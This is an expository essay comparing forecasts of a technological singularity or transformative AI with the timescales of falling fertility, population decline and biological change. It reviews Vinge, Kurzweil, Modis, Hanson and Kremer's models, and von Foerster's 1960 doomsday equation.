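# Will the Singularity Arrive Before Biological or Demographic Change Matters?

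## What is being compared

Birth rates have fallen across most of the world since the 1960s, and the world's population will probably start to shrink this century. Over the same period, computer scientists have argued about whether and when machines will become more intelligent than humans. The two prospects seldom appear in the same forecast, although each could affect the other. If very powerful AI is close, it may arrive before a population decline that takes several generations has much effect. If it is far off, the decline may leave too few people to build it. Similar doubts apply to two other slow processes, human genetic change and lawmaking.

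The population in 2100 is a convenient test case. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They write in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Past experience suggests that a recovery is not likely. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has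 fallen low, it has not rebounded.

A shrinking population has fewer workers for each pensioner and perhaps fewer people with new ideas. Nobody knows how to reverse the trend, so it seems worth addressing early. But the blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* that "2100 is not a real year", because a technological singularity will probably come before it. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* quotes Fernández-Villaverde saying at the end of a lecture, "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning."

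### Singularity and transformative AI

The word "singularity" has several meanings, and Alexander's argument works with only some of them. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself, which could do the same. The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993) drew on both men in *Technological Singularity* and treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. The philosopher Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings in use in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, three of which matter for the comparison with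 population.

In the plainest sense, a singularity happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls this a "weak" singularity. This definition concerns only machines, so a superhuman machine sitting unused in a laboratory would meet it without changing any population projection.

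"Singularity" can also mean a limit to forecasting. Vinge described a point "where our old models must be discarded", and his slides for a later talk (Vinge 2005) add that it is "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In its strong form, the idea is that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than every human will do. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) explains the reasoning, though he does not simply endorse it. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same logic you would have to be as smart as such a mind to predict its actions.

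In the mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never does this, because the quantity always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. A quantity that follows C/(T − t), where C is a constant, t is the present date and T is a fixed future date, doubles in half the time remaining before T. With 32 years to go, it doubles in 16 years, then in 8, then in 4, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T. Sandberg writes the general rule as X′ = gX^φ, which means that X grows each year in proportion to X raised to the power φ. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when φ is above 1.

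Sandberg notes that few if any writers believe a real quantity will become infinite. He quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who read the date at which a growth curve reaches infinity as the sign of an approaching change of regime, after which the old curve no longer holds. "Growth singularity" is a fair name for that date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity.

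From here on, "the Singularity" combines the first two senses. It means a point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world so much that forecasts past it lose their value. The definition requires both the intelligence and the change, because a projection for 2100 fails only if the machines have large effects. It is narrower than Vinge's definition, which also counted biological improvement of the human intellect as a route to the same event. Alexander expects genetic engineering for intelligence to bring about the Singularity if AI does not. Including that route would put human biology on both sides of the comparison.

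Yudkowsky warns against mixing different senses of "Singularity" in a single argument. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts both the claim that nobody can see past that arrival and the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old trend. Such trends can at most help estimate when the Singularity would arrive.

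Transformative AI is a less extreme notion than the Singularity. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says readers kept underestimating how large a change this means, and he charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history to show the scale. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Other writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes, such as AI's effect on how companies run, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish these levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*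 (2019). In the strict sense, the term describes an effect on the world, so a system can have all the necessary abilities for years before it counts as transformative. An effect that large could make a population projection wrong without making every forecast worthless.

### How demographers measure decline

The total fertility rate is the number of live births a woman would have by age 50 if, at each age, she had children at the rate observed among women of that age in a given year. The definition in the United Nations' *Total Fertility Rate* leaves deaths out of the calculation. Because the rate is based on a single year, it falls when many women postpone having children and rises again when they catch up, even if each woman eventually has the same number of children.

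Replacement fertility is the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration, usually given as 2.1 children per woman. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. Child mortality in poor countries raises the global figure, which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put nearer 2.2.

These two numbers give the change in size from one generation to the next. To turn that into a speed one also needs the generation time, which is roughly the average age of mothers when their children arrive. In Japan it rose from 26.5 years in 1970 to 31.5 in 2024, by the estimate of Qi (2026), in *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem*. If F is the fertility rate, R the replacement rate and G the generation time, a population with steady fertility below replacement eventually halves every

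H = G × ln 2 / ln(R/F) years.

At a fertility rate of 1.48, each generation is about 70% as large as the one before. The population halves in two generations, or 60 years if a generation lasts 30. The economist Robin Hanson uses this halving time in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* on Overcoming Bias. He also pairs a fertility rate of 1.68 with a halving time of 120 years, but that fits a replacement rate of 2.0. With a replacement rate of 2.1, the halving time is about 93 years.

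The word "eventually" matters because of population momentum, the tendency of a population to keep growing after fertility has dropped. Past growth has left the world with many young people, so births outnumber deaths for decades even if each of them has few children. The UN Population Division attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth it expects up to 2054, to today's youthful age structure. Momentum later prolongs population decline. After decades of low fertility there are few women of childbearing age, so a return to 2.1 children each would not stop the decline at once.

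### Three separate questions

The question is whether AI will transform the world before slow biological or demographic changes have had large effects. Answering it requires a date for each and a comparison of the two, but not a view on whether either process influences the other.

One question is whether the slow changes delay AI. A child born in 2026 turns 25 in 2051, so births from now on can hardly alter the number of working researchers before the middle of the century. If transformative AI comes earlier than that, low fertility can have slowed it only through low birth rates in the past, or through side effects such as the cost of supporting more old people. If it comes in 2090, two further generations of low birth rates will also have affected the number of researchers.

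Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society more than the progress of AI's capabilities does. Their position is compatible with very capable AI arriving soon. Suppose that machines able to do most research exist by 2035, but hospitals, courts and factories take until 2060 to reorganize around them. Two forecasters who both expect these events could still give different dates for AI's arrival, 2035 if they go by what AI can do and 2060 if they go by its effects.

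### Why the faster process may not come first

The processes involved run on very different timescales.

| Process | What the time measures | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A large shift in a human trait | A thousand years |
| Population decline | A fall by half | Tens of years to a century |
| Human generation | From a mother's birth to her child's | Tens of years |
| Major law | From proposal to force | Several years |
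| AI model generation | From one leading model to its successor | A year or less |

AI has by far the shortest cycle in the table, but that does not mean it will reach its decisive point first. Estimating when it will get there also requires knowing how much changes in each cycle, which is hard to infer from the cycle's length, and how much change is needed in total.

Suppose a machine capability doubles every year but starts at a millionth of the required level. A million is about 2^20, so the capability takes about 20 years to reach that level. In that time, a population that halves every 60 years shrinks to 2^(−20/60), or about 79%, of its original size. It loses about a fifth of its people, even though its halving time is 60 times as long as the capability's doubling time.

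Whether the machine arrives first depends on how much population loss counts as decisive. If society gets into serious trouble only when half the people are gone, that takes 60 years, and the machine arrives 40 years earlier. If a 10% loss is enough, because pensions or research budgets have no slack, then at the same rates of change the trouble comes after nine years, when the machine is at about a two-thousandth of the required level. The result also depends on the starting gap and the doubling time. If the capability begins at a billionth of what is needed, the wait is 30 years and the population falls by 29%. If it begins at a millionth but doubles only every three years, the wait is 60 years and the population halves.

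The example also shows why people living through such a race could misjudge it. Ten years in, the population has visibly shrunk by a tenth, while the machine has a thousandth of the required capability and looks useless. One year before the end, it still has only half of that capability. Sandberg describes a similar argument by Yudkowsky that AI could improve quickly from a very low level without anyone noticing much until it passed through the narrow range of human ability.

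This arithmetic leaves out two features of the real case. First, the world's population is not yet falling, and the UN projects a loss of about 1% between the peak and 2100. Even if the population peaked earlier, at 9 billion in 2056, and immediately began halving every 60 years, about 5.4 billion people would remain in 2100. Momentum makes the first years of a decline slower than that. Second, there is no agreed scale for machine intelligence, so "a millionth of the required level" would be very hard to observe. Walsh remarks that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on how one measures it, and that the same progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

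### The main views

Vinge expects technology to continue the work of evolution far faster than natural selection can, which would make biological change too slow to matter. In the economist Michael Kremer's long-run model, which Sandberg summarizes, larger populations produce more ideas and those ideas support still larger populations, so population itself drove the acceleration. Alexander thinks AI, or failing that genetic engineering, will very probably remake the world before falling birth rates can do great harm. Hanson fears the opposite order, in which a shrinking world economy nearly stops innovation for centuries, perhaps before anyone has built human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species, and they expect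 human institutions to set the pace of change.

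## The view that technology continues evolution at a faster pace

The oldest form of the comparison is between machines and natural selection. Natural selection solves problems by trying out variations on living animals, and most of the variations fail. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can imagine the results of different actions, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Developments that people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come within a century.

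Vinge also wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and a phrase like "within thirty years" sets no fixed deadline. He based the dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on the analogy with evolution, so someone could accept the whole analogy and still expect the event in 2300.

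### Moravec's ratio

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems grew during human evolution. Computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he wrote.

Fossils offer a rough check. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, cites two trends over the past 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body volume to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million years. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so the largest brain doubled every

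1 / (1/50 + (2/3)/70) ≈ 34 million years.

Dividing by a computing doubling time of one to two years gives a ratio of 17 to 34 million.

The human lineage moved faster than that average. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil writes that the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, and he contrasts this with computers, whose capacity doubles yearly (Kurzweil 2005, ch. 1, "The Six Epochs"). At that pace, a brain would take about 4.6 million years to grow from 750 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, which makes the ratio two to five million. Moravec's ten million lies between the two results and is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate.

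The ratio is enough to show that technology will matter sooner than natural selection of this kind. At Kurzweil's pace, the brain grows by about a sixtieth of a cubic centimetre per century, so it would barely change even if human-level AI took another 500 years. Some human traits may shift faster than brain size, and deliberate genetic change could be much faster still. Population decline is also far faster than brain growth, and the ratio can't show whether AI will arrive before that decline matters, because it gives no date for AI's arrival.

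It also compares brain volume with instructions per second, which are different quantities and both crude measures of intelligence. Kurzweil concedes that neither brain size nor computer capacity determines intelligence by itself.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil generalized the comparison into a "law of accelerating returns," which holds that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues biological evolution. He argues that evolution accelerates because each stage produces a new way of handling information, which the next stage then uses. DNA recorded the results of evolutionary trial and error and eventually produced animals with brains. Humans could form abstract models of the world and use their hands to build what they imagined. Technology then developed from simple tools into devices that store and evaluate information themselves.

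Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge next. By "the Singularity" he means a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. His use of the word differs from the sense in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, because he expects no distinction between human and machine to remain. He also says growth rates will stay finite.

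Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. A century contains ten doublings, so the twenty-first century would bring 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much progress as the twentieth. He puts this at about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Adding up a rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives closer to 15,000 years, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

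Kurzweil's evidence for the long acceleration is his chart "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, such as the origin of life, the invention of printing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it occurred, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The gaps between milestones shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil says the line does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources show the same trend.

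On such a chart, a straight line at 45 degrees means that the wait from each milestone to the next is a fixed share of the milestone's age. If the share is a half, milestones occurred 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and they converge on the present, which is just the year in which someone draws the chart. Part of the slope is also unavoidable, because recent milestones can only have short waits. If a milestone is 20 years old and its successor is already on the chart, the wait between them was under 20 years.

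Kurzweil does not use the chart to predict a date. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line into the future, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He wrote that these graphs were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. In his view, a valid forecast needs a time axis in calendar years and some reason to think the trend will not saturate.

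### Who picks the milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to the fifteen lists because he had compiled the data himself. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) writes that everything in Kurzweil's opening graphs came from two of Modis's articles. He had looked for independent lists but only partly succeeded. One arrived without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only one dated list, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole span from the big bang to the Internet. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

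This weakens the claim that the choice of events makes no difference, but some evidence remains. By Modis's own count, twelve of the lists were independent, and evenly spaced milestones would not produce such a line. More fundamentally, Modis (2012) suggests in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that there may be no acceleration at all on the largest scale, only the appearance of it, because people know more about recent events and rate them as more important. He recalls being told that Facebook belonged on the list because it mattered as much as the Internet, and wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

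Modis mainly argues that growth in nature follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, rather than staying exponential. The rate of growth on such a curve is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still possible. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, but it later flattens towards a ceiling.

To apply this to history, he defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to that time. He fitted an exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve that describes an S-curve's rate of growth to the changes brought by 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. The bell curve fitted slightly better, which he calls a weak argument in its favour. The two curves give very different dates for future milestones.

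| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential fit, each wait between milestones is slightly less than half as long as the one before, which implies a growth singularity around 2023, a date that has passed. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones the exponential trend implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared.

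His logistic forecast did better, but it placed the next milestone ten years too late. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, now counts AI as that milestone and dates it to 2023. He expects the next milestone around 2050 and thinks the pace of transformative change may soon begin to slow. On his latest list, though, the gaps between milestones since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest, so the dates do not yet show a slowdown.

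The two lists also give quite different dates. In the 2012 version, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and humans domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. In the 2026 version, fire comes first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* follows at 300,000. The invention of agriculture moves from about 19,000 years ago to about 10,000. Some of the difference arises because each date in the older list averages a cluster of events, but choosing which events belong in a cluster is a matter of judgment. Modis acknowledges the subjectivity and calls the method a heuristic.

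Another weakness of S-curves is that their ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Modis's fit to world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion people. His fit to the past two thousand years levels off around the year 2700 at 1,750 billion, nearly 200 times as high.

Kurzweil accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, so the dispute is about how much growth remains. Modis concluded in 2006, from cases such as American oil production, that a trend that has begun to look explosive will grow less than 100-fold more. Kurzweil replied in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, that Modis confuses single technologies, which do saturate, with the longer trend that continues as one technology replaces another. Based on the physics of computation, he expects room for a further trillions-fold improvement in how much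 computing a dollar buys. Modis had argued that a chain of small S-curves lies within a larger one, which also saturates. That may be true, but a trillion is about 2^40, so with one doubling a year the larger curve could still rise steeply for another 40 years. Kurzweil's answer is a strong argument against an early end to progress in computing, but it doesn't address the flaws in the milestone chart.

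Modis also connects the expected slowdown with population. In his fit, world population grew fastest in 1997, and his curve for the complexity of society follows 23 to 25 years later. That lag is roughly the time a newborn needs to become a contributing adult. He says the match does not prove causation. If the connection were real, slower population growth would already be holding technology back.

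### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson avoids the problem of choosing milestones by measuring world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it for the distant past from population figures, assuming that people then lived near subsistence. Hanson used this series but replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of prehistoric population, based partly on genetics. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

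He describes this history as a sequence of "growth modes", each with a constant doubling time. A new mode begins as a small part of the old economy. It grows at its own faster pace until it outweighs the rest. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

A large value of *a* makes the transition sharp, and a small positive value makes it gradual. Hanson chose the starting levels, doubling times and values of *a* that brought the curve closest to the data on a logarithmic scale. The average error was 1.7%. The fit did not include brain growth, which he added from the fossil record as an earlier mode for comparison.

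| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The doubling time of 6.3 years is shorter than the world economy's actual doubling time, which was about 15 years. In the fit, the transition from farming to industry is very gradual and was still under way when Hanson wrote. The economy would approach a doubling time of 6.3 years once the transition was complete.

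Hanson estimates the next mode's doubling time by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier three. The current doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the earlier speed-up factors of 246, 152 and 144 gives, to within rounding, his estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year. In a scenario Hanson sketches, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

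He estimates the arrival date similarly, by assuming that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The hunting and farming modes give sample dates of 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when he published this version in 2000. The 16 doublings of brain growth give 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson also tried a formula that adds four exponential terms, and its average error was almost the same, at 1.8%. But it gives possible arrival dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, and the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. The close agreement between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks therefore depends on a formula that the data barely favour.

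Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. World product grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth, while the preferred version forecast only 22-fold because it placed the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. The preferred version's estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right. Hanson concludes that the model predicts timing less reliably than growth rates.

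Applying his rule to an earlier transition leads to the same conclusion. A forecaster in the farming era who knew the figures for brains, hunters and farmers could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups. This gives a doubling time of 3.7 or 6.0 years for the next mode, close to the fitted 6.3. But if the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, they would have predicted that industry would come to dominate around the year 3200, about 1,200 years later than in the fit. An error of the same number of doublings would be about eight years today, because doublings are now shorter. Even so, the forecast is imprecise, since the sample dates already range from 1963 to 2162.

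Growth since 2000 provides another test of the preferred curve, which implies that world product would double in about 13 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that it doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth was about a third slower than the curve implies.

Separate growth modes may not exist. Roodman fits the history of world product since 10,000 BC with a smoothly accelerating curve, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations". His median date for the growth singularity is 2047. Hanson found that a simple hyperbolic curve, with an average error of 10%, fitted his data much worse than his modes did. However, his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so his model should fit more closely.

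Prehistory could help decide between them, but Hanson calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. His model implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without the sudden revolution in human behaviour that some archaeologists place 50,000 years ago. He cites two finds in support, stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later sites. Both finds count against a sudden revolution, but they could also fit a smooth curve like Roodman's.

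The main difficulty is that the sample contains only three speed-ups. The first compares brain size with economic output, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable, so only two transitions between economies remain. His estimates also varied considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), published the same month, used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, and put fast growth about a century and a half away.

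Still, the record is good evidence that much faster growth is possible. Farming populations grew far faster than foragers, and industrial economies grew far faster than farming ones, whatever the exact numbers. People in the earlier eras would have found the later growth rates absurd. The world economy has recently taken 15 or 20 years to double, but that is a poor reason to think it always will. The same record is consistent with another speed-up in almost any decade of this century and much of the next.

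### Hardware and capability

Computing, which Hanson mentions, is the obvious candidate for a new growth mode because hardware has been doubling every year or two for decades. Hanson also points out that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. A fast-growing part very rarely transforms everything else. So the speed of computing makes a transformation conceivable, but doesn't make it likely at any particular time.

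Predicting when hardware will allow human-level AI also requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, whose circuits detect edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the same work. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS. Elsewhere, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he calls this kind of scaling a "risky extrapolation". Personal computers in 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, a millionth of his figure for the brain. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, which would last until 2017 at one a year or 2037 at one every two years. He therefore expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

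Enough computing power does not guarantee intelligence, and Moravec's own history of AI describes a long period when researchers hardly benefited from faster hardware. Computers became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but the amount spent on each research machine fell just as quickly, from $10 million for a supercomputer to $10,000 for a workstation. The typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he compares to the brainpower of an insect. Predictions of AI progress based on the price of computing would have been wrong for those thirty years.

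Chess, where large companies did pay for powerful machines, shows a closer connection. Computers rose from beginner level in 1956 to beating the world champion in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Deep Blue won with about a thirtieth of the power that Moravec assigns to a human brain, so a machine can match people at a narrow task with much less computing power than a brain has. Deep Blue's success also took what he calls "a handful of good ideas", and nobody can predict from hardware trends when such ideas will come.

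The AI pioneer John McCarthy made this objection to Kurzweil in *The Reality Club* (2002). He agreed that human-level AI would come and revolutionize society, but thought it required fundamental conceptual advances. These might take five years or 500, though he doubted they would take 500. Kurzweil denies that he equates intelligence with speed. In his reply to Modis, he calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and argues that software has also been improving exponentially. He cites a production-planning problem that a computer could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. This is a good reply to the charge that only hardware is advancing. But the planning problem was well defined from the start, while the advances McCarthy thought were needed concerned problems that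 nobody yet knew how to state so precisely.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power alone can move the date by decades. At a 1992 workshop Vinge describes, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons compute much more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. If computing power doubles every one to two years, hardware would match the brain between 2002 and 2012 for the smaller gap and between 2025 and 2058 for the larger. Vinge thought the software would probably take longer.

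## The view that population growth drove the acceleration

The world's population and output were growing faster and faster long before computers existed. One explanation is that more people have more ideas, which lead to technology that can feed a larger population, and each round of this loop takes less time than the last. On this view, the acceleration lasts only as long as better technology keeps leading to more people, so falling birth rates would end it.

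### The loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the argument its best-known form in a 1993 article, using population estimates that go back a million years. His model combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that people have as many children as their food supply allows, so better technology leads to a larger population while incomes stay near subsistence. The second is that each person has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, which everyone can then use, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries.

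The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people. Because population keeps pace with technology, its own growth rate is proportional to its size. If N is the population and C is a constant,

(1/N) × dN/dt = N/C, or dN/dt = N²/C.

One factor of N is there because more parents have more children, and the other because more people have more ideas. To solve the equation, divide both sides by N². The left side is then the speed at which 1/N falls, so 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date. If that date is t₀, then

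1/N = (t₀ − t)/C, or N = C/(t₀ − t).

This is hyperbolic growth again, with its growth singularity at t₀.

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gives a version with separate equations for people and for what he calls fitness, which includes knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Fitness sets the growth rate of population, and population sets the growth rate of fitness. Together they imply

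dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T is another constant. While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is close to exponential. The second term takes over once there are enough people. So a long early period without much acceleration, which Yakovenko finds between 10,000 and 3000 BC, is compatible with the loop.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known fit of a hyperbola to population is older than Kremer's model. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, projected that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

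The paper's reasoning was about cooperation more than invention. In most species, crowding makes animals compete for food, so growth slows as numbers rise. Humans can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then make the coalition more effective, and growth would speed up as numbers rose. The authors let the growth rate vary with N^(1/k), where k is a number to be fitted, which gives

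N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and chose the constants that fitted best:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average. Since k is almost exactly 1, the curve is nearly the simple hyperbola above, with K in place of C.

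K determines how many person-years each doubling of the population takes. In a hyperbola, that total is the same for every doubling, K × ln 2, or about 124 billion person-years. A larger population accumulates that total faster, so it doubles sooner. Growing from half a billion people to a billion takes about 179 years on this curve, and growing from 4 to 8 billion takes about 22.

The fit's estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its error range runs from 2021 to 2032, so it could not single out a day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says the exact date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

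Earlier rulers could also have used the formula to estimate the date from the population figures of their own time. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The formula does worse when run backward, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The equation's figures for three later dates can be set against UN estimates of the actual population.

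| Year | Equation | Actual population | Equation ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.4 |

The world population was about 8.3 billion in October 2026, a month before the supposed doomsday, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

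The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. That makes the forecast look better than it was, because the actual growth rate diverged from the equation's earlier. The equation implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.9% in 1993, but actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then declined. The population grew faster than the equation implied in the 1960s and more slowly later, so the two errors cancelled out for a while.

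The curve would have failed even if birth rates had stayed high. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the curve predicted a population doubling every six months by the end of 2025. Even with unlimited food, a human population can't grow much faster than doubling every generation. The curve's doubling time fell below 25 years around 1977, so biological limits would have pushed growth below the curve within a decade or two.

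The demographic transition, in which people had fewer children than they could feed, ended the acceleration. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for this, which is a fair objection to the equation because it has no term for people's choices. But the paper did discuss birth control. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half, or slightly more than two children per family. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk, and no central mechanism caused this decline.

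*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter that a woman in Nova Scotia sent von Foerster in November 1960, after reading about the paper in *Time* magazine. She argued that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

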